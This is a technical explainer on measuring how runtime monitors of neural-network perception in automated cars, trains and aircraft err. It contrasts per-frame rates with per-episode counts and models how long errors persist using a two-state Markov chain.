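# Counting a perception monitor's alarms and misses by frame and by episode

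## Frames, episodes and the errors a monitor can make

A runtime monitor checks whether a machine's perception is reliable while the machine is operating. Automated cars, driverless trains and mobile robots perceive their surroundings largely through neural networks, which turn camera images or lidar scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. Such a network can miss a pedestrian and still produce a list that looks normal. The monitor raises an alarm when it detects signs that the list may be wrong, so that the machine can brake, stop or hand control to a person.

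How well a monitor works depends on how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses an error. Researchers usually measure both by the frame, treating each image or scan as a separate trial. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that monitors for lidar-based detectors have so far also judged each frame in isolation. But perception errors and alarms tend to last for many frames in a row, so the number of affected frames can differ greatly from the number of events a driver or safety engineer would recognise.

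### A car at ten frames a second

Consider a car with one forward camera and a detector, a neural network that draws a box around every vehicle in the image. A frame is one sensor reading and the perception output computed from it. The camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour.

The monitor checks one assumption, that the detector has not missed a vehicle in the car's own lane. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain that a running system has no access to the ground truth, so a monitor must look for errors indirectly. It can compare several sensors, apply knowledge of the physical world, check that the output stays consistent over time, or inspect the network's decision process. Suppose this monitor compares sensors and raises an alarm whenever the radar shows something solid in the lane where the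 detector has drawn no box.

An alarm triggers the fallback, the action that keeps the car safe when its perception has failed. Here the car brakes and asks the driver to take over. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023) suggest a milder fallback, in which the system analyses the image a second time before it calls on a human.

On any one frame the detector has either missed a vehicle or not, and the monitor has either raised an alarm or not, which makes four outcomes. Schwaiger and colleagues give enough figures to fill in such a table for a monitor of their own. A second network looks for body parts, and when it finds a head or a hand with no detected person around it, the monitor warns that the detector has missed someone. They ran it on 11,691 photographs from the MS-COCO image collection. With one of their three detector designs the counts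 were these (the bottom row is subtraction from their totals):

| | Detector missed at least one person | Detector missed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alarm | 1,283 correct alarms | 228 false alarms |
| Monitor stayed silent | 1,938 misses | 8,242 correct silences |

The monitor flagged 1,283 of the 3,221 photographs with a missed person, a detection rate (or recall) of 40%. It also flagged 228 of the 8,470 photographs in which the detector had missed nobody, a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Both are per-frame rates, the fractions of frames on which a given outcome occurs. The choice of denominator matters, because the same 228 false alarms are 2.7% of the error-free photographs and 15% of all the alarms. In a vehicle, according to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), false alarms reduce the availability of the system, while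 low recall lets perception errors through.

The four counts are enough for separate photographs, because they do not form a sequence. The camera on the car, however, takes an image every tenth of a second, and consecutive images show nearly the same scene.

### Why errors last

At 50 km/h the car moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so a network that failed on one image will probably fail on the next for the same reason. Low sun shines into the lens until the road bends. A parked van hides most of a cyclist for as long as the car, the van and the cyclist stay in line. A distant car covers too few pixels, and stays too small for another few seconds. A trailer lying on its side resembles nothing in the training data, and this is still true thirty frames later.

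Much of the mathematics of perception nevertheless assumes independence. A tracker is software that links detections from successive frames into objects with a history, and the standard probabilistic tracker treats each missed detection as independent of the others. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call this assumption unrealistic and show two scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. In one, the detector has been finding a distant car for some time, then misses it for three timesteps before finding it again. They attribute the misses to the distance and to black surfaces absorbing the laser light. In the other, the detector repeatedly mistakes a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles beside the road, taken together, for a vehicle until the viewing angle changes.

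They also calculate how assuming independent misses affects a tracker's estimate. In their example, the distant car is present throughout, the tracker starts out 99.9% sure that it exists, and the detector has a 5% chance of missing a car that is present. After three misses in a row, a tracker that treats the misses as independent puts the probability that the car exists at 0.11, while a tracker that allows for lasting misses puts it at 0.875.

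Some errors are intermittent: a detector may find an object in some frames and miss it in others, even though the object stays in view. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes this flicker in YOLOv3, a widely used detector. The same detector can flicker on one object and miss another in every frame, so one should measure how long errors persist before converting a per-frame rate into anything else.

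### The detector's errors and the monitor's errors

Both the detector and the monitor can produce false positives and false negatives. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses FP and FN for the detector's errors and fp and fn for the monitor's. In the example of the car, the detector's error is a vehicle in the lane without a box. This is the violation the monitor should detect, and a violation episode is a continuous stretch of time in which that condition holds. The monitor raises a false alarm when it reports a violation that does not exist, and it misses when it reports nothing during a real one. Both components' errors can last for some time, but they need not last equally long.

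A detector's error becomes dangerous when it lasts. Salvi and colleagues study a car approaching a stopped car. Their tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive missed detections, so a lapse of one frame or even five does no harm. By their calculation, five more misses in a row after those nine lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, that is 1.4 seconds from first miss to crash.

The monitor has a deadline, the latest moment after a violation begins at which an alarm still leaves time to avoid harm. The detection delay is the time from the start of the violation to the alarm. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose perception module runs at 10 frames a second. The car keeps moving while an error goes unnoticed, and after too long a delay even full braking cannot prevent the collision. A violation episode therefore counts as missed if no alarm comes before its deadline, even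 if one comes later.

The monitor's mistakes persist independently of the detector's. When the road passes under a steel bridge, for example, the radar may return a strong echo and the monitor may raise a false alarm that lasts until the car is underneath, even though the detector correctly draws no box. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues built can easily make such lasting errors because it predicts detector errors from the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and the blur, brightness and contrast of the image. Most of those inputs hardly change within a minute, so if the monitor is wrong about an overcast street at noon, it will probably stay wrong for the length of the street. A monitor's errors can also be brief, as when its raw signal switches on and off throughout a three-second violation.

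A monitor can also miss a violation for its entire duration, so the driver is never warned. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has an open investigation into crashes of Tesla cars that were using the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The system relies on cameras alone and includes a monitor, called a "degradation detection system", that should recognise when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. In those the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Glare and airborne dust are lasting conditions, so the failures look like whole episodes missed or caught after the deadline. These crashes alone do not give a miss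 rate, which would also require the number of episodes in which the warning came in time.

### What changes with the unit of counting

An alarm episode is a stretch of alarm frames that counts as one alarm under a stated merging rule. The false-alarm rate per frame determines the number of alarm frames but not the number of episodes. For illustration, a monitor running at 10 frames per second with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per frame produces 36 alarm frames in an hour of driving with nothing wrong. Those frames could form anywhere from 1 to 36 episodes. If they are scattered, the driver gets 36 separate alarms, about one every 100 seconds, each with a jab of the brakes, which few people would tolerate. If they come in runs of 18, the driver gets two alarms, each lasting 1.8 seconds. A filter that ignores brief alarms would remove the scattered ones but might leave both of the long ones.

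Detection rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose a test contains 100 violations of 20 frames each, and the monitor raises an alarm on 1,800 of the 2,000 frames, a detection rate of 90%. If it flagged 18 frames of every violation, it caught all 100, and the missed frames hardly matter unless they delayed the first alarm. If it flagged every frame of 90 violations and none of the other ten, those ten ran their full two seconds without warning. The four-outcome table is the same in both cases.

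A monitor can detect most violation frames yet miss most episodes, because long violations supply more frames than short ones. If a test contains one three-minute stretch of fog, which the monitor flags throughout, and ten two-second violations, all of which it misses, the detection rate per frame is 90%, but the monitor detects only one of the eleven episodes.

Published figures also depend on whether errors are counted by frame or by episode. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate how often errors in a car's perception would lead to a collision. They ran a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in all. Their model uses the number of frames, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper misprints the unit as errors per second). Using the three episodes instead would give 2.1 errors an hour, and the estimate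 for this academic detector would change from a collision about every 0.4 hours to one about every 2.4 hours (calculated from their figures).

One uninterrupted miss leads to at most one collision, which favours counting episodes, but a longer miss has more time to coincide with a dangerous situation on the road, so the number of frames matters too. Oboril and colleagues point out that in 1,000 frames, one miss of 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames give the same error rate of 0.5, although the difference in practice is large. They leave the duration of errors to future work.

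The safety case of Salvi and colleagues is even more sensitive to whether misses persist from one frame to the next. They put the detector's miss rate for relevant cars at about 23% of frames, assume a stopped car every 500 metres at 40 km/h, and conservatively assume that every such miss ends in a crash, which gives about 18 crashes an hour. In their own scenario, however, a crash requires fourteen misses in a row. If misses were independent between frames, the chance of that would be about one in 770 million. If a miss on the first frame always lasted, the chance would stay at 23%. The measured 23% is compatible with both cases, and the car's safety depends almost entirely on which is closer to the truth.

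### Who needs which count

Per-frame figures suit people who train and compare monitors. A learned monitor needs a label for every training example, and the frame is the natural example. When two monitors run on the same labelled frames, their per-frame rates are a fair test of which one better separates good frames from bad ones. Yatbaz and colleagues compared monitors this way, setting thresholds so that each monitor flagged 95% of the frames on which the detector had missed an object. A monitor that saw only the current lidar scan raised false alarms on 81.8% of the error-free frames, while an otherwise identical monitor given four successive scans did so on 75.9%. The difference is decent evidence that recent history helps, and measuring it did not require grouping frames into episodes.

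The same number is of very little use to a driver. It means that an alarm would be on for three quarters of the time when nothing is wrong, but that could be one continuous alarm or hundreds of short ones. The per-frame rate still has some value to the driver as a share of time, because an episode count would record an alarm that stays on for an hour as only one alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a low-cost supervisory signal and do not claim that it could ensure safety on its own.

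A safety argument needs rates per hour and per violation. Accident statistics are given per hour or per kilometre, so a claim that a car is as safe as a human driver must use the same units. Oboril and colleagues calculate that matching a human on the motorway, with roughly one severe accident in 100,000 hours, allows one severe perception miss in about 20,000 hours. A monitor helps the car meet such a target only when its alarm comes before the deadline, so the relevant measure is the share of violation episodes in which it does. The per-hour alarm count matters most directly to drivers. Salvi and colleagues note that frequent false alarms mean frequent requests for the driver to take over, and a driver experiences each request as one event.

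Regulators have begun to ask for both frame-level and episode-level measures. In July 2026 NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) required Tesla to supply counts of true and false positives and negatives for its visibility monitor, together with the thresholds behind them. It also required the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, the time from recognition to the driver's alert, and the number of visibility alerts during each drive that ended in a crash. Tesla could take the counts from a labelled set of images, but the delays and the alerts per drive require recordings in which someone has marked when each episode began.

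## Check whether errors persist, then convert per-frame rates

Converting a per-frame rate into episodes per hour, or into the chance that a monitor misses a whole violation, also requires the persistence probability r, which is the probability that an error on one frame is also present on the next. If the recording is in its original order, r can be estimated by counting how often errors continue to the next frame.

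### Two rates to compare

The per-frame rate, p, is the share of all frames that have an error. The share of frames with an error among those directly after an error estimates r, the probability that an error in one frame is followed by another in the next. If errors were independent, the two rates would agree apart from chance, because an error in one frame would not change the probability of an error in the next. An r far above p means that errors persist.

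Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 360 of the 36,000 frames in an hour without violations, so p is 0.01. Of the 360 frames that follow a false alarm, 324 are also false alarms, so r is 0.9, ninety times the overall rate. The other 36 are quiet, and each marks the end of a run. The hour therefore had 36 runs of false alarms, averaging ten frames.

False alarms have to be counted over frames without a violation, and the monitor's misses over frames inside one. A pair of frames counts only if both belong to the same stretch of the same recording. If the error is a missed object, the count has to follow each object, because a detector that misses a van on one frame and a cyclist on the next has made two one-frame errors, even though the frame record shows a run of two. A test set of separate photographs has no consecutive frames, so it can provide an estimate of p but not of r.

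r also depends on the frame rate. Errors that last two seconds on average give an r of 0.95 at 10 frames a second and 0.983 at 30. Anyone who borrows r from another system should first convert it into an average error duration in seconds.

Once the two rates are known, the next step is to plot the share of runs that lasted at least L frames against L, with the shares on a logarithmic axis. If an error is equally likely to continue however long it has already lasted, the points fall on a straight line. If they flatten out to the right, the recording contains outages much longer than the average run suggests, and the last formula below will understate them.

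### A two-state chain for errors

A Markov chain is a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. The chain needed here has two states, error and no error. From the error state it stays with probability r and leaves with probability 1 − r. From the other state it enters an error with some probability q. Over a long recording errors must begin as often as they end, so (1 − p) × q = p × (1 − r), and q follows from p and r:

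q = p(1 − r) / (1 − p)

Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) used this chain in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* to simulate neighbouring cars dropping out of a vehicle's view. They fixed the share of missing observations and set the average dropout to one second, which gives an r of 0.96 at their 25 frames a second.

Three results follow.

Every run has a first frame. It has a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on, so its mean length is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

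Each run of consecutive error frames has exactly one last frame, so counting last frames counts runs. A frame is an error with probability p, and an error frame is the last in its run with probability 1 − r, so at F frames an hour there are on average F × p × (1 − r) runs. If each run counts as one episode, this is also the number of episodes per hour.

The probability that a given run of n consecutive frames are all errors is p × r^(n−1), where p is the probability that the first frame is an error and r is the probability that an error continues into the next frame.

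The first two results hold even where the Markov model is wrong, because the number of error frames divided by the number of runs is the mean run length, whatever the mixture of lengths. Only the third relies on r staying the same throughout a run. It is therefore necessary to check the plot before estimating the chance of a long miss, but not before using F × p × (1 − r) to calculate the number of alarms per hour.

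Independence is the special case in which r equals p. The table shows how far assuming it can mislead, using a violation of 20 frames (two seconds in the running example) and a monitor that misses 20% of violation frames. The figures are calculated from assumed values.

| Persistence probability r | Mean run of misses (frames) | Chance of missing all 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 1.25 | 0.00000000000001 |
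| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.075 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.17 |

The per-frame miss rate is 20% in every row. If frames were independent, the monitor would miss about one such violation in 100 trillion. With r at 0.95, it would miss about one in 13. The formula also uses the overall per-frame miss rate for the first frame of the violation. If the monitor does worse at the start, when fog is still thin or an object is still far away, p should be the miss rate on first frames.

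The same formula gives values within the range that Salvi and colleagues' safety case left open. At their 23% miss rate, the fourteen consecutive misses that lead to a crash occur in about one in 36,000 approaches if r is 0.5, and in about one in 17 if r is 0.9.

### An aircraft that looks again

Published safety analyses rely on the assumption of independence. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its heading angle, and a controller then steers the plane accordingly.

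They added a run-time guard, which counts as a monitor here. They had extracted rules from the values of the network's internal neurons to pick out images on which the network's estimate is likely to be off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another. If ten readings in a row fail the check, the system aborts and goes to a safe state. In a set of 11,108 images, 1,983 (17.9%) failed the check.

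Their model treats each check as independent, with a 17.9% chance of failure. The probability that ten given readings all fail is therefore 0.179^10, or about 3.4 in 100 million. This makes the probability of aborting very small in their results, which they take as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works.

But in their model the repeat readings happen before the plane moves, so all ten images would show the same patch of tarmac in the same light. They did not measure r, the probability that a failed reading is followed by another failure, so any value is an assumption. If r is 0.95, the probability that ten consecutive readings all fail is 11%. If the reading just before those ten passed, the probability is about 0.7%, still some 200,000 times what it would be if the readings were independent. If the check always gave the same answer from the same spot, the probability would be 17.9%, the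 same as for a single reading.

An abort is a safe outcome, so none of this shows that the guard makes the plane less safe. It does affect how often the plane would stop on the taxiway and wait for help, which an airport would want to know. It also weakens the idea behind the guard, that a second look is likely to be better than the first.

In the steering analysis, the network put the plane in the class for one particular direction of turn on 30% of the images in which it was heading straight. The model also redraws this error at each step, so the simulated plane has a good chance of correcting itself immediately. A real plane might keep turning for as long as a misleading shadow stayed in its camera's view.

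Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and they call relaxing this assumption a challenging but important task. Their confidence intervals for the safety probabilities account for the limited number of images but are still calculated assuming that readings are independent.

### How a confusion matrix becomes a Markov chain

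A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. TaxiNet's analysts used such a table to build a model of a moving aircraft. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes the simplest version of this kind of method.

Their car drives along a road divided into cells, towards a point where a pedestrian may be standing on the pavement. At each step the perception system labels what is there as a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and the controller speeds the car up or slows it down in response. For every position and speed the car can have, and every possible label, the algorithm finds where the controller would take the car next and adds the label's probability, from the confusion matrix, to the probability of that move. The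 result is a Markov chain over the car's positions and speeds, and standard software can use it to compute the probability that the car stops where it should.

This chain differs from the two-state one above. The car's next position depends on its current one, but its perception errors don't depend on earlier errors. The pedestrian stands still throughout, and the label is a new draw from the same column of the matrix at every step.

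The paper's worked example happens to show that the independence assumption can err in either direction. The matrix gives a real pedestrian the right label with probability 10/15 and the label "object" with probability 2/15. A car that starts at top speed stops correctly only if it reads "pedestrian" or "object" on nine steps in a row and "pedestrian" on the tenth. If the labels are independent, the probability of this is (12/15)^9 × 10/15, which is 0.0895 (the paper misprints it as 0.895). If the perception system instead settled on one label and kept it, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", with probability 0.67.

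When errors persist across frames, long runs of errors and long runs without errors are both more likely than if errors were independent. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk of failure for a system that fails only when every frame is wrong, and overestimates it for a system that fails if any frame is wrong.

Later work has relaxed the assumption but not dropped it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model of perception from sample runs of the system, then tests the resulting guarantees in a new setting. It still draws the surroundings at each time step from a single distribution, so in the model, low sun could blind the camera at one step and be gone at the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides operation into scenarios, each with its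 own conditions, and bounds the probability of an error over any sequence of them. A high error rate can therefore last as long as a scenario does. Within a scenario, though, the distribution of perception outputs depends only on the current condition and system state, not on whether the previous frame had an error.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Even when nobody has measured r, the probability of missing every frame of a violation is at most the smallest per-frame miss rate among those frames. This holds however the frames relate, because a monitor that misses them all must miss the one on which it performs best. In the illustration with a 20% miss rate on every frame, the bound is 0.2, compared with 0.075 from the chain with r at 0.95.

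*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) builds a safety argument on this bound. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes fully as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold. It hits the obstacle only if it overestimates the distance on every frame until the remaining distance is shorter than its braking distance. Because successive sensor readings are dependent, the paper uses the smallest per-frame miss rate instead of multiplying the rates. If the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and at least one frame of the approach has a chance below 0.001 of overestimating the distance, the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km.

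Meeting this cautious bound takes many samples. Suppose the approach contained 20 frames. If errors were independent across frames, a detector that missed the obstacle on 70% of them would reach the same 0.001 miss rate for the whole approach. The bound instead requires a miss rate of at most 0.1% on at least one frame. By their calculation, showing this takes about 26,500 samples for a detector whose true miss rate is half that limit, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds and a 2% risk of a false claim.

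Using the bound also requires knowing which frame has the lowest miss rate. Picking the lowest of many measured rates favours a frame that did well by chance in the test. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest instead using the miss rate over frames sampled at random from the approach, which is also a valid bound because the minimum can never exceed an average. The sampling must not depend on the detector's output. Collecting frames whenever the detector reports an obstacle nearby would leave out the cases in which it detects nothing.

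To prove a system unsafe, they reverse the reasoning. They expect an overestimate on one frame to make another more likely on the next, so the most optimistic assumption they allow is that errors are independent, in which case the miss rates multiply. If the car fails its target even under that assumption, the system is unsafe. Independence is not strictly the best possible case, because errors could be spread so that each approach has exactly one correct frame, but few real detectors are likely to behave that way.

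Under the two arguments, the illustrative monitor's chance of missing a 20-frame violation is between 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.2. That range is too wide to guide a decision, and measuring r is usually the easiest way to narrow it.

The probability of at least one false alarm in n frames is at least p and at most n × p, because adding the per-frame probabilities counts cases with several alarm frames more than once. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per frame, the chance of at least one alarm in a minute of driving (600 frames) is at most 0.6. If frames were independent, it would be 0.45. Under the two-state chain with r at 0.95, it is about 0.03, because the same number of alarm frames is grouped into a few long alarms. Over an hour, n × p is 36, which is above 1 and so puts no useful limit on the probability.

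### What lasting dropouts do to the systems that use perception

The bounds and formulas cover only the perception output or the monitor. Experiments have to show whether the persistence of errors also matters to the systems that use that output. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (Zhu and Feng, 2025) provides the clearest test. It simulates an intersection in Singapore where 3% of the cars are automated and report the vehicles they see to the traffic lights, which set their timing to keep delays short.

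A traffic simulator of this kind has no camera or lidar images, so some rule must decide which vehicles an automated car detects. Zhu and Feng compared three rules. The first lets the car detect every vehicle within 54 metres. The second drops vehicles at random, at rates taken from a real lidar detector, rising from 3.1% of those within 10 metres to 79.3% of those beyond 50. The third is their own neural network, MIDAR, which is trained to predict whether that lidar detector would have found a given vehicle, based on the positions and sizes of the vehicles around it. It accounts for vehicles hiding one another.

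Averaged over ten simulation runs, vehicles lost 58.1 seconds with perfect detection, 63.6 seconds with random dropout and 76.8 seconds with MIDAR. The average number of observed vehicles was similar under random dropout and MIDAR. Zhu and Feng attribute the difference in delay to the pattern of the detection gaps. An automated car stuck behind a lorry cannot detect anything ahead of the lorry while following it, so the traffic lights give too little green time to a queue that appears empty. Under random dropout, a vehicle missed at one moment is usually detected at the next.

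That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of persistence. MIDAR's misses are clustered in both space and time, and either kind of clustering could make the traffic lights perform worse. In one of the ten runs, delays were also shorter with MIDAR than with random dropout. A version of MIDAR without one of its inputs, an estimate of how many laser rays reach each vehicle, gave 84.1 seconds, so the size of the effect depends on how the model is built.

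The second experiment is firmer in one respect, because it includes the detector itself, running on simulated lidar data. It reconstructed the paths of all vehicles on an 800-metre stretch of motorway from what 2% of them detected. The average position error was 1.525 with the real detector's output, 1.522 with MIDAR and 1.372 with random dropout. Random dropout had the right miss rates at each distance, but it made the reconstruction error look about 10% lower than it was.

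Other systems are less sensitive to whether errors persist. Kılınç and colleagues predicted whether a car on a motorway was about to change lanes while hiding some of its neighbours from the predictor, either independently on each frame or in bursts averaging one second. With 60% of the neighbour observations missing, bursts clearly lowered the accuracy of methods that model the distribution of the observations, while methods based on decision trees did about equally well under both patterns. The test was mild because the predictors always had the target car's own speed and acceleration, by far the most informative inputs. When the experimenters hid those in bursts too, the accuracy of one distribution-modelling method fell to roughly 65%. Letting it use the past 3.2 seconds brought its accuracy back to around 85%.

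### How long real errors last

Direct measurements of run length are harder to find than miss rates. The three severe misses that Oboril and colleagues found lasted 5.7 frames on average, which gives an r of about 0.82, but three runs are too few to show how run lengths are distributed.

The time a detector takes to find a new object is an indirect measure of whether its errors persist. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) assumes that a detector finds an object with the same probability d on every frame. The average delay before the first detection is then 1/d − 1 frames, or a quarter of a frame when d is 0.8. Real delays broadly followed the predicted distribution, apart from an anomalous region in the tail. The model may be good enough for estimating the average delay, but a monitor with a deadline fails when the delay falls in the tail, where the model was inaccurate.

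Measures of flicker can also be used to estimate r. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) defines a "fragment error": for each object, count how often its status switches between detected and missed, divide by the number of frame-to-frame steps, and average over all objects. Runs of misses begin as often as they end, so in a long recording the fragment error is close to 2p(1 − r), where p is the miss rate averaged over objects in the same way. Therefore r ≈ 1 − (fragment error)/(2p). With a miss rate of 0.2, a fragment error of 0.02 would mean an r of 0.95, while independent misses would produce a fragment error of 0.32. Fragment error can be misleading as a quality score, because an object that the detector never finds counts as perfectly stable.

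It is not rare for a detector to miss an object on every frame. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) counted how many people in its test videos were never detected, where a single box with enough overlap counted as a detection. Using nearly all the detector's output, 18% of the trajectories had no detection. After discarding the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence, the share rose to 55%. Person detectors have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are out of date, but they still show that some people were much harder to detect than others. If every person had the same chance of being missed on every frame, and stayed in view for 50 frames (an assumed figure), 18% could go undetected throughout only if the detector missed 97% of all appearances.

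### Where the chain breaks down

Real errors are often a mix of many brief flickers and a few long outages, and one value of r cannot describe both. For example, an invented hour might contain 100 runs of errors, 90 lasting one frame and ten lasting 50 frames each. That makes 590 error frames and a mean run of 5.9 frames, so r is 0.83. Under the chain, about one run in 9,000 would reach 50 frames, but in this example one in ten does.

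The same mistake affects the estimated chance of an error on 20 consecutive frames, p × r^(n−1). For this hour the formula gives 0.05%. A direct count gives 0.86%, because each of the 10 runs of 50 frames contains 31 stretches of 20 frames, so 310 of the 35,981 stretches in the hour consist entirely of errors. The formula therefore understates the risk by a factor of 18. The straight-line plot would have shown the problem, because the run lengths drop steeply at first and then hardly at all.

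Differences between scenes can also look like persistence. Suppose that nine daylight recordings each have a miss rate of 1%, one equally long recording from a dark road has a miss rate of 90%, and misses are independent within each recording. Pooling the ten gives a p of 0.099 and an r of 0.82, which wrongly suggests that misses persist. The pooled chain gives a 0.2% chance of missing 20 frames in a row, but the true figure across the ten recordings is 1.2%, nearly all of it from the dark road.

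Real persistence can be separated from differences between recordings by computing p and r for each recording, or by shuffling the frames within each recording and computing the pooled r again. Shuffling destroys any persistence but keeps the differences between recordings, so whatever r remains is due to those differences. In the example, it would still be 0.82. Because the pooled r depends on the mix of scenes in the test, a fleet that drives more at night would see a different p and r even if the detector behaved exactly as before in each scene.

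Differences between objects need similar treatment. Motro and Ghosh's tracker gives every object a hidden yes-or-no property, "detectable", which carries over from one frame to the next through its own Markov transition. An object that the detector has found steadily is then less likely to be missed in the next frame. If the transition does not depend on the previous value, their model reduces to ordinary independent misses.

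With enough recorded violations, one can skip the model and count the share that the monitor missed from beginning to end. If there are too few, the next best option is to estimate the chance of a long miss from the run-length plot, using the long outages on its right-hand side rather than extrapolating from the short ones.

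## Decide what counts as one violation, one alarm and one miss

Counting missed violations directly requires a rule for where each violation begins and ends. Two testers with the same recording and monitor can report different miss rates because they divided the recording differently, and published tests rarely state their rules in full. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices a tester makes when comparing a detector's output with the truth. When Hoss applied the list to an earlier test of his own, he found that the publication had left out five details, including a rule that excluded objects hidden from the sensor.

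Each choice changes the count, so a tester should make them all before running the monitor. A tester who chooses afterwards may be tempted to pick whichever rule gives the better result.

### Where a violation starts and ends

Suppose a detector misses a cyclist for three seconds, and a lorry hides the cyclist for the middle second. A tester who leaves out hidden objects records two violations of one second each, while a tester who keeps them records one violation of three seconds. Hoss points out that either can be reasonable. A system could remember a cyclist it had already seen, or pick up a radar echo from beneath the lorry, but the miss might not matter if the driving software assumes that someone is behind the lorry anyway.

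Counting misplaced boxes as violations also requires a limit on position error. The tracking benchmark of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, accepts a box if its centre lies within 2 metres of the object's true centre, while Hoss's own test used 1.5 metres. If a box's error hovers around the limit, the violation switches on and off from frame to frame. Separate limits for starting and ending a violation prevent this. For example, a violation could begin when the error exceeds 2 metres and end only when it falls below 1.5 metres.

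The tester also has to choose whether to timestamp each object list with the time the sensor took the image or the time the list reaches the driving software. Capture time leaves out the computing time. With arrival time, a network that needs 0.2 seconds per image produces a violation of about two frames whenever an object appears. Arrival time is the right choice for checking a deadline, because the car cannot act on a list before receiving it.

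### How long an error must last to do harm

Rules like these produce many violations of one or two frames, most of them harmless. Hoss allows testers to leave out a single missed frame if they can prove it was irrelevant to the driving task, which requires knowing how the car responds to perception errors.

One way to work this out comes from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a safety case template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), that connects a perception component's errors to crashes. Its central concept is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario, in which a wrong action by the car would end in a crash, with the sequences of frame errors that would cause that action. For a car waiting to turn left across traffic, these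 are the sequences that make the oncoming lane look free for too long. The probability of a crash from one pattern is the product of how often the scenario occurs, how often a harmful sequence occurs within it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.

The stopped-car case that Salvi and colleagues used comes from this work. A car travelling at up to 40 km/h brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop 4 metres behind a stationary car. After nine misses in a row, the tracker drops the stationary car, the road ahead appears empty, and the moving car may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues combined a physical model with simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that makes a crash unavoidable. That interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and starts 19.65 metres from the stopped car.

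Simple arithmetic reproduces the result. At that distance a gently braking car is doing about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration it is doing 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and at its strongest braking, 2.86 m/s², it needs 15.4 metres to stop. At 10 frames a second the interruption lasts five frames, and adding the nine misses before it gives a harmful run of 14. At the fourteenth miss, therefore, braking can no longer prevent a crash, though the impact would come later.

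The number 14 is specific to this car, and most cars can brake much harder on a dry road. With braking at 6 m/s², an interruption starting at the same place could last about one second, and the harmful run would be roughly 20 frames.

The minimum length of a violation has a large effect on the total. Suppose there are 1,000 runs of misses with an average length of five frames, and they follow the two-state chain, so that r is 0.8. If one frame is enough, all 1,000 count. About 168 last at least nine frames and interrupt the braking, and about 55 last at least 14. A tester who sets the minimum at 14 frames has few violations left for testing the monitor, and discards about 113 after which the car might have to brake hard.

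### From frame errors to a harmful sequence

ISCaP uses a "linking expression" to relate a detector's per-frame test results to the harmful pattern, which is a sequence of frame errors. The expression is a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence in terms of the probabilities of those errors.

In the stopped-car case, the linking expression is the probability of at least 14 misses among the 55 frames of a gentle stop from 40 km/h, if misses are independent. The detector missed the car ahead on 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes, which Salay and colleagues raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. At that rate, the formula gives about one harmful sequence in 87,000 approaches. With crowded scenes included and a stopped car assumed every 500 metres, their bound is one crash in about 126 hours of driving at the speed limit. If every missed frame were counted as a crash, as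 Salvi and colleagues did with another detector, the same measurements would give 5.5 crashes an hour, about 700 times as many.

That improvement relies on errors being independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent, but if a car's surface reflects badly, the problem recurs in every frame. They concede that for unusual cars one miss probably means that all later detections will be misses too, and that such cars need a different linking expression.

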